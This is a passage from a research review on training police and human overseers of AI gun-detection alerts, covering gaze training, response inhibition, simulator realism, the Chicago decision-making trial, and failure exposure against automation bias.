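Gaze training aims to give officers better evidence before they decide whether to shoot. A face attracts attention, but the hands and hips show whether someone is about to use a weapon. In the German trial reported in *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Heusler and Sutter gave police cadets half an hour of theory and an hour of practice at looking at the hands and hips. Cadets fired at circles, then at silhouettes with various objects in their hands, then at life-sized photographs of people, and learned after each exercise which decisions had been wrong. The control group spent the same amount of time practising shooting at shapes quickly and accurately.

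The trainers also told cadets to keep the gun pointed at the ground for longer, because a gun at eye level hides the suspect's hands. Before training, cadets in the gaze group aimed at the suspect for an average of 2.25 seconds before firing, and afterwards they aimed for a quarter of a second.

Each test contained one scored video of an armed man and one of an unarmed man. Heusler and Sutter report the overall scores and how many cadets improved or got worse. Together, these figures imply the results below, though for the control group they only narrow the results to a small range.

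| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze group: armed man not shot | 12 of 35 | 0 of 35 |
| Gaze group: unarmed man shot | 11 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Control group: armed man not shot | 3–6 of 25 | 1–4 of 25 |
| Control group: unarmed man shot | 10–13 of 25 | 2–5 of 25 |

Gaze training helped cadets recognise and shoot the armed man, but wrongful shootings fell at least as much in the control group. If we treat each group as one person, sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.9 to 3.3 with gaze training and from about 1.0 to 2.5 without it. The gaze group's advantage may partly reflect its worse start, because it missed a larger share of armed men in the first test. The cadets' average time to fire at an armed man fell from 1,083 to 820 milliseconds and their threshold moved slightly towards shooting, so the fall in wrongful shootings did not come from greater reluctance to shoot.

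Wrongful shootings also fell sharply among cadets who had practised only on shapes, and Heusler and Sutter suspect that the first test was itself good training. Its briefing had described the man in the videos as a fugitive who was "most likely armed", and several cadets shot him when he pulled out a passport or a wallet. By the second test, everyone had learned that the warning could be wrong. This resembles failure exposure, except that the faulty warning came from a briefing and not a machine. The cadets may also just have become familiar with the videos.

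The trial has other weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes to each kind of training, and technical faults lost the second test results of nine cadets, all from the control group. Olma and colleagues followed it with a properly randomised trial of 45 officers who had an average of 13 years' service. The training consisted of an 18-minute instructional video followed by shooting practice with gas-powered pistols, and the whole experiment took 50 minutes.

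Gaze training again made correct shots faster, cutting the average time from 969 to 551 milliseconds, while the control group's time hardly changed (948 to 931). But nobody in either group shot an unarmed person, before or after training, so the trial couldn't show whether the training reduces wrongful shootings. It also can't rule out that the extra speed makes them more likely. Each of the 22 officers in the gaze group faced only one scored unarmed suspect after training, so even a true error rate of 12% could have produced no errors.

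For an overseer, the equivalent of gaze training would be learning which parts of an image distinguish a real gun from objects that a detector mistakes for one. Teaching people where to look for a threat improved recognition or speed in both trials, which supports training of this kind. The trials give less reason to expect that people who find real threats sooner will also clear harmless cases more reliably.

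### Practice at stopping

Response inhibition is the ability to hold back or cancel an action. Psychologists train it with two computer tasks. In a go/no-go task, people press a key for most items but must not press it for a few. In a stop-signal task, they begin to respond to every item, but sometimes a signal to stop appears a moment later.

Performance on a stop-signal task depends on a race between the process that produces the response and the process that cancels it. The computer delays the signal by a further 50 milliseconds after each success and brings it forward by 50 after each failure, until the person manages to stop about half the time. At that point both processes finish at about the same time, so

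stopping time ≈ typical response time − delay of the stop signal

If someone normally responds in 540 milliseconds and stops half the time when the stop signal comes after 300 milliseconds, they need about 240 milliseconds to stop.

*Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (Biggs, Cain and Mitroff, 2015) tested whether such practice reduces wrongful shootings. Civilian participants played a shooting game in which they had to spare non-combatants. Participants with poorer inhibition shot more non-combatants, as did those who reported trouble controlling their attention, but a general tendency to act hastily made no difference. Some participants then did three one-hour sessions of inhibition training, using stop-signal and go/no-go tasks, while others practised visual search. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting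 Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training*, the inhibition group afterwards shot fewer non-combatants and the search group showed no change. People with the most symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder improved most.

The comparison with visual search makes it unlikely that replaying the game or expecting to improve explains the result. It does not show whether the trained participants saw better or held their fire more. Rovers (2019), in *Does stop-signal training improve response inhibition and reduce shooting errors*, a master's thesis at Radboud University in the Netherlands, points out that Biggs and colleagues also combined two kinds of practice, did not measure whether people's stopping time improved, and did not make the game threatening.

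Rovers tried to fill these gaps in a study of 44 students. The students faced two animated opponents in a car park, and a mistake with one of them always triggered a very loud noise. They had 800 milliseconds to shoot if the opponent drew a gun, or to press another key to lower their own gun if the opponent drew a phone. In 35% of trials, the opponent put the object away after a moment, and the students had to cancel whichever response they had begun. Between two sessions of this task, 31 students did stop-signal practice at home and 13 did go/no-go practice, for 22 minutes a day over six days.

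Both groups became more accurate and stopped about 26 milliseconds faster, with no significant difference between them. The loud noise made students respond sooner but did not affect their accuracy or stopping time. The home practice probably didn't cause the improvement, because students in the stop-signal group were no better at the practice task on the last day than on the first. The 560 trials of the shooting task that everyone completed in the first session may have helped more. Both points are uncertain because no group went without inhibition training and only 24 students completed everything as instructed.

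The response times suggest that some of the improvement came from caution. In the second session, students took 25 milliseconds longer to respond to guns, but their responses to phones were no slower. The drift diffusion model can reproduce this pattern without any improvement in the evidence. Suppose a person starts with the typical values given earlier for the photograph task, finds guns as easy to recognise as phones, and then becomes slightly more cautious (*a* rises from 1.13 to 1.17) and leans less towards shooting (*b* drops from 0.556 to 0.515). Responses to guns then take about 23 milliseconds longer, and responses to phones take the same time. Wrongful shootings fall from about 9% to 7%, while failures to shoot rise from about 5% to nearly 6%.

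Experienced officers may benefit more. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues used exercises with live ammunition to test the approach in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?* According to Olma and colleagues, experienced police officers did three computer tasks a day for four weeks to train attention, inhibition and visual processing speed. They improved at the shooting exercises, and a control group did not. Because the course trained several skills, the improvement can't be attributed to the inhibition training specifically.

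### A trial that measured sensitivity

Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, reported sensitivity and threshold separately. They randomly assigned 73 students to one of two online courses, each with six half-hour sessions, and published their analysis plan in advance. In both courses, students looked at five photographs of people at a time and decided whether anyone was holding a weapon. In one course, students also had to ignore a bright red distractor in half the trials, which the researchers expected to strengthen inhibition.

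In the transfer test, students saw a picture of an armed or unarmed person in one of two windows for half a second. They had to press the key for that window if the person had a gun, and do nothing otherwise. Sensitivity rose by about the same amount in both groups, and the threshold did not change significantly in either, so the distractor had made no detectable difference.

Harris and colleagues read this as evidence against the training. It is evidence against adding a distractor, but weaker evidence about stop-signal practice, because ignoring a red shape is not the same as cancelling an action. The improvement in both groups is more interesting for overseers. After looking for weapons in up to 480 sets of photographs each, the students were better at telling armed people from unarmed ones and no more reluctant to respond. Plain practice at recognising weapons may have achieved this.

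Every student had weapon practice, so repeating the test could also explain the gain. Visual search practice had not helped the participants in Biggs, Cain and Mitroff's game. Adding a group that took the tests without any weapon practice would have been an easy way to separate the two explanations. Dropouts add to the uncertainty, since only 49 of the 73 students stayed long enough for the main comparison.

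### Stopping and vetoing

Stop-signal practice most resembles a veto, because it trains people to cancel an action already under way. Go/no-go practice and exercises with unarmed role-players train people to hold back a response they have not yet begun. The virtual-reality game that Michela and colleagues gave to police trainers combines this kind of restraint with control of arousal. In some sessions, the players' peripheral vision widened as they breathed more slowly and deeply, which made it easier to respond correctly. Breathing exercises alone and practice at hitting a target under fire don't train people to stop an action or hold one back.

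Stop-signal tasks only partly resemble vetoing an AI recommendation, though. In these tasks, a computer signals when to stop, for example by turning a white ball orange. An overseer gets no such signal and has to notice that the recommendation is wrong. Stop-signal practice covers only the last of the four steps in a veto, putting the decision into effect. Stopping 26 milliseconds faster also saves less than 1% of a three-second deadline, so an overseer would probably benefit more from recognising the error sooner.

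Holding back can be the wrong habit for an overseer who has to act to stop a false alert. Rovers's task is closer to this situation than most, because students had to press a key to lower the gun when they saw a phone. Training for overseers could similarly have trainees cancel false alerts with the controls they will use at work.

### How long the gains last

Few trials tested people again after more than a few days. Heusler and Sutter ran their last test on the day of the training, as did Olma and colleagues. When Biggs, Cain and Mitroff published their results, they still had to find out how long the effect of inhibition training might last (Duke Today, 2015). Four of the trials included a later test.

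| Trial | Last test after training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues | 1 month | Sensitivity still higher than before training, equally in both groups |
| Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans | 4 months | Fear still did not reduce trained officers' accuracy |
| Di Nota and colleagues | 12 months | No significant difference in errors |
| Andersen and colleagues | 18 months | Fewer errors for 12 months, then a return towards earlier levels |

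The longest follow-up, by Andersen and colleagues, suggests refresher training about once a year. That interval is a guess from one study without a control group. The officers probably also practiced between follow-ups, because Canadian police typically take regular use-of-force tests, and the follow-up scenarios themselves gave them more practice. The gains might fade sooner in people who never repeat the exercises.

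Officers could attend Di Nota and colleagues' follow-up only if they were on a day shift and their supervisor released them. Just 38 of the 82 trained officers and 27 of the 105 from the waiting list came back. Those who returned did not differ detectably from the others in age, experience or earlier results, but each group made so few errors that the follow-up could have missed a lasting benefit.

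Physical skills taught in short courses can fade. Di Nota and colleagues cite a comparison of three American police academies that taught recruits defensive and control tactics in one session, in a block of sessions or in sessions spread over time. Each skill received less than 80 minutes of training. Recruits improved at first under every schedule but had lost the gains by the long-term follow-up. Recognising a false alert is a different kind of skill and may last longer, but an organisation that tests its overseers only on the day of the course will not know whether they can still recognise false alerts a year later.

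## How realistic training must be and whether it carries over to real police work

Most of those trials tested people in much the same set-up they had practised in. Trainees who do better in these tests may have become better at recognising weapons, or they may just have learned how that simulator behaves. More realistic training might carry over better to real police work, but it usually costs more, and the kind of realism worth paying for depends on the skill being taught.

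### Three kinds of fidelity

Visual fidelity is how closely a training scene looks like the real situation, and stress fidelity is how closely it reproduces the bodily arousal. Decision fidelity is whether trainees must use the same cues and choose among the same actions as they would at work. Bennell and Jones similarly distinguish physical, physiological and psychological fidelity.

Realistic stress seems to matter most for aim, since practice under fire helped officers stay accurate when afraid. Learning to recognise a weapon may require little more than practice with the right cues. Li and Cui describe a 20-minute course in which people practised telling guns from harmless objects, first in still pictures, then in complex scenes and finally in videos, with immediate feedback on each answer. A control group practised on letters. Afterwards, among the 87 participants, those trained on guns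 made 0.48 errors on average, compared with 1.34 in the control group. They also looked at the object sooner, after 0.39 seconds instead of 0.46.

Realistic-looking scenes can still demand too little judgement. *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios* repeated Olma and colleagues' trial with a larger group of police cadets and again found that video-based training improved performance. But although the films showed angry faces and handguns, the cadets made so few wrong decisions that the researchers wondered whether the task was too easy. More realistic graphics won't teach trainees to recognise difficult harmless objects if the ones shown are easy to recognise.

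### The same officers on video and in person

*Police lethal force errors and stress physiology during video and live evaluation* (Di Nota, Huhta and colleagues, 2023) compared the video and live scenarios in a Canadian police service's annual use-of-force test. Each of 187 officers faced three filmed scenarios projected onto a screen and two live ones with actors or instructors in furnished rooms. Three of the five scenarios did not call for lethal force.

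| | Video | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Shot when they should not have | 7.55% | 0% |
| Failed to use lethal force when they should have | 2.69% | 1.61% |
| All lethal force errors | 5.92% | 0.81% |
| Average peak heart rate (79 at rest) | 115 | 127 |

The percentages correspond to 28 wrongful shootings in 371 decisions on video and none in about 184 decisions in live exercises. Officers made fewer errors in the live exercises, which also raised their heart rates more. But people move more in live exercises, and movement raises the heart rate, so this is not good evidence that arousal helped them.

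The content of the scenarios differed too. The live scenario that did not call for shooting involved a person in a mental health crisis, which may have prompted officers to talk first. Officers could also talk to the people on the screen, but a recording can't react. The video format may therefore have removed a choice they would have at work, which is a loss of decision fidelity. Di Nota, Huhta and colleagues suggest other causes, including the extra mental effort of processing a projected scene, figures shown at the wrong size, and facial expressions that are harder to read on a screen. To separate these causes from the effect of content, researchers would have to film and stage the same encounters.

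These appear to be the same 187 officers whose first test supplied the starting error rates for the one-day breathing course. If so, the officers made almost no errors in two of that test's five scenarios, so no course could have reduced errors much in those two. This would be another reason the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

### Virtual reality and live training

Virtual reality lets trainees move around inside a scene, which a projected film does not. *Virtual reality training for police officers* (Kleygrewe, Hutter and colleagues, 2023) compared virtual reality with live role-play during the annual training of 237 Dutch officers. In the live exercise, officers guarded a lawyer's office for about 40 minutes, until two attackers threw smoke bombs and opened fire. In virtual reality, smaller groups patrolled around a building in three scenarios of about six minutes each.

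Among the 54 officers with heart monitors, peak heart rates averaged 137 beats a minute in live training and 126 in virtual reality, but instructors had told officers not to run while wearing the headsets. Average heart rates were about 90 in both formats, and officers rated the two about equally stressful. They reported more mental effort in virtual reality (53, compared with 46 in live training, on a scale up to 150).

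Some of that effort probably went into coping with the equipment. Officers who often played video games reported less effort, while those who had symptoms such as dizziness or headaches reported more effort and more stress. Officers who felt more engaged in the scenario also reported more effort and stress. Officers can therefore give the same stress rating for different reasons, and discomfort from a headset does little to prepare them for fear of an attacker. *Strengths and challenges of virtual reality training* recommends giving officers time to get used to the equipment first. It describes virtual reality as suitable for mentally demanding tasks, such as searching rooms or handling domestic disputes, and live training as better for running and quick movement.

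Adding pain does not always make training more stressful. In *No pain, no gain*, Kleygrewe, Hutter and Oudejans (2023) trained 219 officers with or without a pain stimulus, on a screen-based simulator and in virtual reality. They found that without pain, virtual reality was more stressful than the simulator. Pain raised stress on the simulator but not in virtual reality, and it did not increase the feeling of being inside the scene in either. The researchers concluded that virtual reality was realistic enough without pain.

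Other research on virtual reality also focuses on bodily responses. *Heart rate variability in police research*, a review, describes an experiment in which seeing a complete virtual body caused stronger responses than seeing a partial one. The review describes findings on virtual reality for police training and assessment as mixed. Stronger responses do not show that trainees would make better decisions at work, and the Dutch comparison of virtual and live training did not measure decisions.

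*The effect of virtual reality simulation on police officers' performance and recovery* (Binsch, Oudejans and colleagues, 2022) tested a real task. Some of the 46 officers prepared for a surveillance job by exploring a virtual copy of the venue. *Virtual reality training for police officers* reports that this preparation was more effective than the other kind, for both performance and recovery afterwards. But knowing a building's layout in advance is a different benefit from learning to judge an unfamiliar person in a second.

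### Opposite findings on race

If the format affects how many errors officers make, it might also affect which people they shoot. *The Reverse Racism Effect* (James, James and Vila, 2016) reviews several button-press experiments by Correll and colleagues in which police officers and civilians were quicker to "shoot" armed Black men than armed white men. In experiments by Plant and colleagues, participants also shot more unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones, although in police officers this bias tended to shrink with repeated trials. Correll and colleagues found no racial bias in officers' errors, so even the button-press results do not all agree.

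James and colleagues tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, in a simulator with life-size filmed suspects and a converted handgun, and found the reverse. Officers shot unarmed white suspects in 54 of 387 scenarios (14%) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (under 1%). They also took about 0.2 seconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white suspects. The paper describes officers as slightly more than three times less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects, but based on its counts, the odds of shooting an unarmed suspect were about 22 times as high when the suspect was white.

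In a timed sorting test of unconscious associations, 96% of the officers linked Black faces with weapons more readily than they did white faces, but their scores did not predict whom they shot.

James and colleagues consider three explanations. The films of white suspects might have been more threatening. Officers might also have tried to look unbiased in front of researchers, but James and colleagues doubt this, because nobody had told the officers that race was a subject of the study and 0.2 seconds leaves little time for a deliberate choice. They think it most likely that officers worried about the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person, and that this worry had become a habit. In terms of the decision rule, such officers treat wrongly shooting a Black suspect as a worse error than wrongly shooting a white one, so they require more evidence.

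Differences between the films are harder to rule out. James and colleagues matched the suspects' behaviour, language and distance from the officer, but the actors, their clothes and the length of the films varied. Each officer saw at most seven unarmed white suspects and five unarmed Black ones, so one or two films in which a white man reached for his wallet in an unusually alarming way could account for most of the 54 shootings. The researchers checked whether errors clustered by officer but don't report checking whether they clustered by film, and in Pleskac and colleagues' Milwaukee simulator the scenario affected decisions more than the individual officer did. The Spokane gap is also suspiciously large, at about 1.36 on the z scale, compared with 0.89 for the effect of a dispatcher's false report of a gun. Two earlier studies by the same laboratory found the same pattern, but if they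 used the same films, the additional participants don't rule out a difference between films.

James and colleagues reasonably object that button-press tasks make participants press a button whether they shoot or not, whereas a real officer holds fire by doing nothing. They also object that still photographs leave out movement and whether the person is cooperating. They argue that simulators are better, citing strong bodily responses and widespread use in police training. Neither shows that officers make the same choices in a simulator as on the street.

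An immersive format does not always reverse the bias against unarmed Black suspects, which remained in the Milwaukee simulator when suspects were not antagonistic. The conflicting results must therefore depend partly on something other than format, such as the films, the police department or what officers had heard beforehand. A direct test of format would have the same officers judge the same films, once by pressing a key and once by firing at the screen.

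### The Chicago trial

Neither kind of test can show whether training changes what officers do on duty. Dube and colleagues examined this in a randomized trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers. They suspected that stress and time pressure make officers settle on the first explanation that comes to mind, so their course, Situational Decision-making, taught officers to consider other explanations.

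Officers learned to notice their own stress, think of more than one explanation for what they saw, and compare possible responses. They discussed common mistakes, such as assuming the worst or taking someone's behaviour personally. In one exercise, they described a scene as a camera would record it, without guessing at anyone's intentions. In another, they listened to a recorded radio call with a partner and discussed what they might find on arrival. This is close to treating a dispatcher's report as a hypothesis.

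The course had four sessions of four hours, usually several weeks apart, with about 16 officers and four trainers in each. The first two sessions were mostly in a classroom, and the last two were all practical exercises. Officers went through about 12 scenarios in a simulator with life-size figures. About 60% were threatening, so officers could not do well by assuming that everyone was harmless. After each scenario, trainers asked officers what else their evidence could have meant and which details they had left out. Chicago recruits had used simulators since 2014, and Dube and colleagues regard these discussions as the course's distinctive feature.

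The researchers randomly assigned about half the officers in each police unit and shift to the course. The others took various existing courses, more than 100 in all, according to J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025). The trial therefore compared the new course with ordinary training rather than with no training.

#### Laboratory results

About four months after the course, 1,696 officers took a series of tests. In one video, police stopped a driver, who jumped out and ran to a rear door of his car. Small details suggested that he was near a hospital. In the control group, 57.8% of officers said he might need help, and training raised this by 5.8 percentage points.

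Officers also judged photographs of people who might be committing a crime, and they saw some of the photographs for only three seconds. Trained officers remembered slightly more details that contradicted their own conclusion (about 0.10 standard deviations). They also reached that conclusion slightly faster (about 0.06 standard deviations), though the difference in speed could be due to chance. These results suggest that considering other explanations does not have to slow people down.

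In the simulator, the share of officers who shot people posing a direct threat was about 6 percentage points higher with training, while the share who shot other people was less than 1 point higher. That looks more like improved sensitivity to threats than a changed threshold for shooting. But trained officers had practised on the same kind of simulator during the course. The comparison was also a poor test of weapon recognition, because the people who posed no direct threat to the officer included a homeowner with a gun and a man pointing a gun at his wife. Some officers faced a man who pulled out a phone, but Dube and colleagues do not list him in this comparison.

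#### Results on duty

The police department's records covered the first four months after training. The intervals below follow from the standard errors that Dube and colleagues report.

| | Control group | Change with training | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal force, per 1,000 officers a month | 38.1 | −8.9 | −17.8 to 0.0 |
| Discretionary arrests, per 1,000 officers a month | 36.8 | −8.5 | −16.9 to −0.1 |
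| All arrests of Black people, per 1,000 officers a month | 2,017 | −222 | −424 to −20 |
| Days off for injury, per officer a month | 1.18 | −0.57 | −0.92 to −0.23 |

Discretionary arrests, meaning those for offences such as disobeying an officer or disorderly conduct, fell by 23%. Non-lethal force also fell by 23%. Arrests of Black people fell by 11%, while arrests of other people did not change significantly. The rates imply about 120 records of force in the trained group and 150 in the control group, so the force estimate rests on a difference of about 30 records. The true reduction in force could be anywhere from nothing to nearly half. An estimate that is barely statistically significant is also more likely to be too high than too low. However, trained officers worked alongside untrained ones and may have influenced them, which would hide part of the effect.

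The fall in use of force does not necessarily mean that officers made fewer mistakes, because the records do not show which uses were justified. A reluctance to act could have produced the same fall, but two results count against that explanation. Overall activity, including traffic stops and gun recoveries, did not fall, and trained officers lost about half as many days to injury. The injury result has the strongest statistical support of the four, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Complaints against officers did not change significantly. There were only 20 uses of lethal force in the year after training, far too few to show whether the course prevented wrongful shootings.

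The benefits may not have lasted. In months five to eight, trained and untrained officers used force at almost exactly the same rate. Trained officers still made fewer discretionary arrests in that period but not in months nine to twelve, and the reduction in injuries disappeared after four months. The later estimates for force and arrests are too imprecise to show whether or when those effects faded. J-PAL suggests refresher training. It also reports that Ohio's police training commission has approved a recommendation to add the course to training statewide.

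#### What this says about realism

The trial did not compare the course with a less realistic version, so we can't tell how much the simulator contributed. The course also included 18 breathing exercises, some of them during recordings of chaotic emergencies, so reduced stress might explain part of the result. But the officers spent much of their time discussing ambiguous videos and radio calls, which had high decision fidelity because each had several plausible explanations. Training of this kind apparently affected behaviour on the job, even though it did not involve return fire.

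A second field trial had a similar result. *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers* summarises a 2025 study by Sanders and colleagues, who introduced a new national safety course in an English police force in random order. As the title indicates, officers used less force. However, McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026), in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*, describe mixed results from courses that teach officers to calm people down. They used body-camera footage to look for changes in how trained officers communicate, which records of force do not show.

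### How much realism is enough

Realistic cues and choices probably matter more than an immersive scene or a raised heart rate when people are learning to recognise or interpret what is on a screen. The 20-minute weapon course and the Chicago trial both support this, but it is still an inference, because none of these experiments taught the same material at different levels of realism and then compared people's decisions at work.

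Someone who reviews gun alerts at a desk already works with a screen and buttons, so training with real images from the detector, including its typical mistakes, would be more realistic than a live encounter with an actor. The objection that pressing a button differs from firing a gun does not apply to this job, but the training controls still need to match the real ones. If an alert goes ahead unless the reviewer cancels it, practice with separate "approve" and "reject" buttons would teach the wrong habit.

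Simple set-ups also allow far more practice and much better tests. If errors are independent, an officer who wrongly shoots in 10% of harmless cases has a 73% chance of making no mistakes in three harmless scenarios, the number in the Canadian test, but less than a 1% chance of making none with 50 harmless photographs. Bennell and Jones recommend that trainees master basic responses before trainers add difficulties, so an organisation could start with many quick cases and add time pressure or interruptions later.

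Live exercises are more useful for the parts of a veto that involve other people. In the Chicago simulator tests, the largest improvement was that trained officers radioed the dispatcher more, by about 0.41 standard deviations. At Kenwood High School, the cancellation failed to stop the police response. A useful rehearsal there would have included the principal, the school's police officer and the local precinct, and tested whether the cancellation reached the patrol officers before they arrived.

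## Training people on an automated aid that fails

Besides judging threats, an overseer has to learn when a particular machine is wrong. Ordinary practice gives few chances to learn this because a good machine is rarely wrong. In failure exposure, trainers deliberately include wrong outputs so that trainees see the machine's errors before those errors can hurt anyone. Most of the evidence comes from students who ran simulated control rooms or aircraft. Exposure seems to help, but perhaps only with the kind of failure trainees have practised.

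### The first failure

People who are used to a reliable aid often handle its first failure much worse than later ones (the first-failure effect). Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, explain this with two feedback loops. Each correct recommendation raises people's trust, so they check a little less. If nothing goes wrong, they have saved effort, and they check even less next time. A failure lowers trust and increases checking, and this effect is stronger than that of a correct recommendation. In their data, trust took about 20 correct recommendations to recover from one failure.

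Practice alone is unlikely to set off the second loop. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, a trainee who sees 100 of them has a 90% chance of seeing no errors. The trainee would need to see about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Slides on the website of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe a failure rate of 0.1% as a "black swan" that the typical user never meets.

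Earlier training may even make it harder for people to adapt when an instrument fails. In Youmans and Ohlsson's *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, people operated a simulated machine with backup instruments. When an instrument failed, people with prior training did not adapt as well as they could have.

Wrong advice is also harder to handle than missing advice. In a control-room simulation, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, 2015) let people get used to a faultless aid, which then either gave a wrong diagnosis or gave none. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. Since overseers veto recommendations the machine has made, wrong advice is the failure to train for.

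### Warnings and experience

The simplest training is to tell people that the aid can fail. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with letting them experience a failure. In Berlin, 24 engineering students looked after the air supply of a simulated spacecraft. When something broke, an aid normally raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the diagnosis by clicking on readings such as tank levels, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had to write down one reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random.

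The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter gave feedback to make sure they noticed. For the other half, it reported all ten. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, failed to report the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

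| | Only warned | Warned and exposed to unreported faults |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The first row apparently represents 8 of 10 students and 2 of 11. The sample is tiny, but a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The warning alone evidently did little. By the second unreported fault, the students who had only been warned had almost caught up, so they learned about as much from one failure on the job as the others had from the training. The drawback is that most of them made an error first.

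Other research suggests that people can believe a warning without acting on it. In two experiments lasting up to four days, people heard that an aid was less reliable than it was. They kept a lower opinion of it throughout, but this did not seem to change how much they used it.

### Practice with the wrong failure

Exposure to unreported faults reduced omission errors but not commission errors, which are the ones a veto should prevent. The comparison of commission errors is imperfect because the wrong diagnosis came last, after the aid had failed to report two faults in the test itself, so by then both groups had been exposed to that kind of failure. The students' earlier behaviour is better evidence that exposure did not teach them to doubt the aid's diagnoses. During the first nine faults, both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. The exposed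 students had learned to doubt the aid when it reported no fault, and they requested about 19 readings a minute when there was no alarm, compared with 14 in the other group.

Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier Berlin experiment in which some participants received wrong diagnoses during practice. Those participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not keep a closer watch when there was no alarm. Exposure didn't eliminate the problem, since Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of the participants in that experiment followed a wrong diagnosis.

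A later experiment tested both kinds of failure a week after training. Forty-five people practised for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, sometimes failed to report faults, or sometimes misdiagnosed them. Those who had practised with unreported faults relied very heavily on the aid when it later gave a wrong diagnosis. Across the experiment, people made many more errors after wrong diagnoses than after unreported faults. The three kinds of training also produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the three-hour test.

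To learn to doubt a gun alert, trainee reviewers probably need to practise on false alerts. Showing them a real gun that the detector missed would prove that the detector is fallible, and might teach them to watch the other cameras, but it may not teach them to doubt an alert.

It is unclear how narrow the benefit is. Noticing an unreported fault and rejecting a wrong diagnosis are quite different tasks, so it isn't surprising that practice at one did not help with the other. None of these experiments tested whether someone who has learned to reject a snack packet that looks like a gun will also reject an umbrella. Distrust can also spread too widely, as it did from one part of a system to others in a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray that Bahner and colleagues cite.

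### One early failure

The strongest result in favour of failure exposure comes from a larger experiment in the same simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students who had first learned to diagnose faults without an aid and passed a test. The researchers told them all that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that they should always check it. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

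| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

One earlier failure of the aid cut the error rate from about 20% to 5%. In the published test, the probability that chance alone would produce such a difference is less than 3%. An exact test is safer with so few errors, and on the same counts it gives about 5%. The result is promising but could easily overstate the benefit.

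Students who had seen an early failure looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide. Their trust in the aid slowly recovered over the two hours, but they kept checking. Ideally, failure exposure would have this effect, leaving people willing to use the aid and still in the habit of checking it.

Reichenbach and colleagues did not report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't calculate the students' sensitivity (d'). The students' extra checking suggests that they had better evidence and were not just more reluctant to accept advice. The experiment also provides little evidence about how long the habit lasts, because the early failure and the final one were at most about two hours apart.

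### Looking without seeing

Some people check the readings and still follow an aid that is wrong. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, 6 had not looked at every reading they needed, but the other 5 had. When the simulation stopped and the researchers asked these 5 what they had seen, 4 could not report it correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid were right. It had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

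Manzey and colleagues found the same thing in an experiment with 56 students. Eighteen followed a wrong diagnosis, even though 11 of them had opened all the readings needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than usual, presumably because something did not fit, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something without noticing it.

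An employer that only records whether reviewers opened an image would count these people as careful. Making overseers name the object they see before they can approve an alert might help, since someone who has to type "crisp packet" has to process the picture. The Berlin experiments didn't test this, and it would use up some of the few seconds available.

### Instructions, prompts and a second person

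Failure exposure takes preparation, so methods that need less of it are worth considering. In *Automation*, a report for NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka describes several tests in which students flew a simplified simulated aircraft. They kept a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. An aid signaled when to press a button, but the students knew that the map and gauges were always right.

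In the first study, 80 students flew with or without the aid. Those with it failed to respond to an average of 2.4 of the 6 events it did not announce, while those without it missed only 0.2 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong instructions, although a glance at the map or a gauge would have exposed the error. They underestimated its accuracy, thinking on average that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Students who thought it erred more often made fewer errors, but a low estimate of its accuracy was clearly not enough to make people check it.

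The second study compared three kinds of instruction, given to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs.

| Instruction before the flights | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and these are the errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

Explaining the errors reduced them by about a third compared with the usual instructions. Skitka reports that it also worked better than ordering people to check, but the published averages and standard deviations don't support that. If the three groups were equal in size, a gap of 0.7 errors could easily be due to chance.

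Even so, a few minutes of explanation seems to have reduced automation bias, which the 2010 review said instructions could not prevent. Students still followed more than two of every six wrong instructions from the aid, and the explanation did not reduce omission errors. Like the Berlin research, the study did not report whether students also rejected more of the aid's correct instructions.

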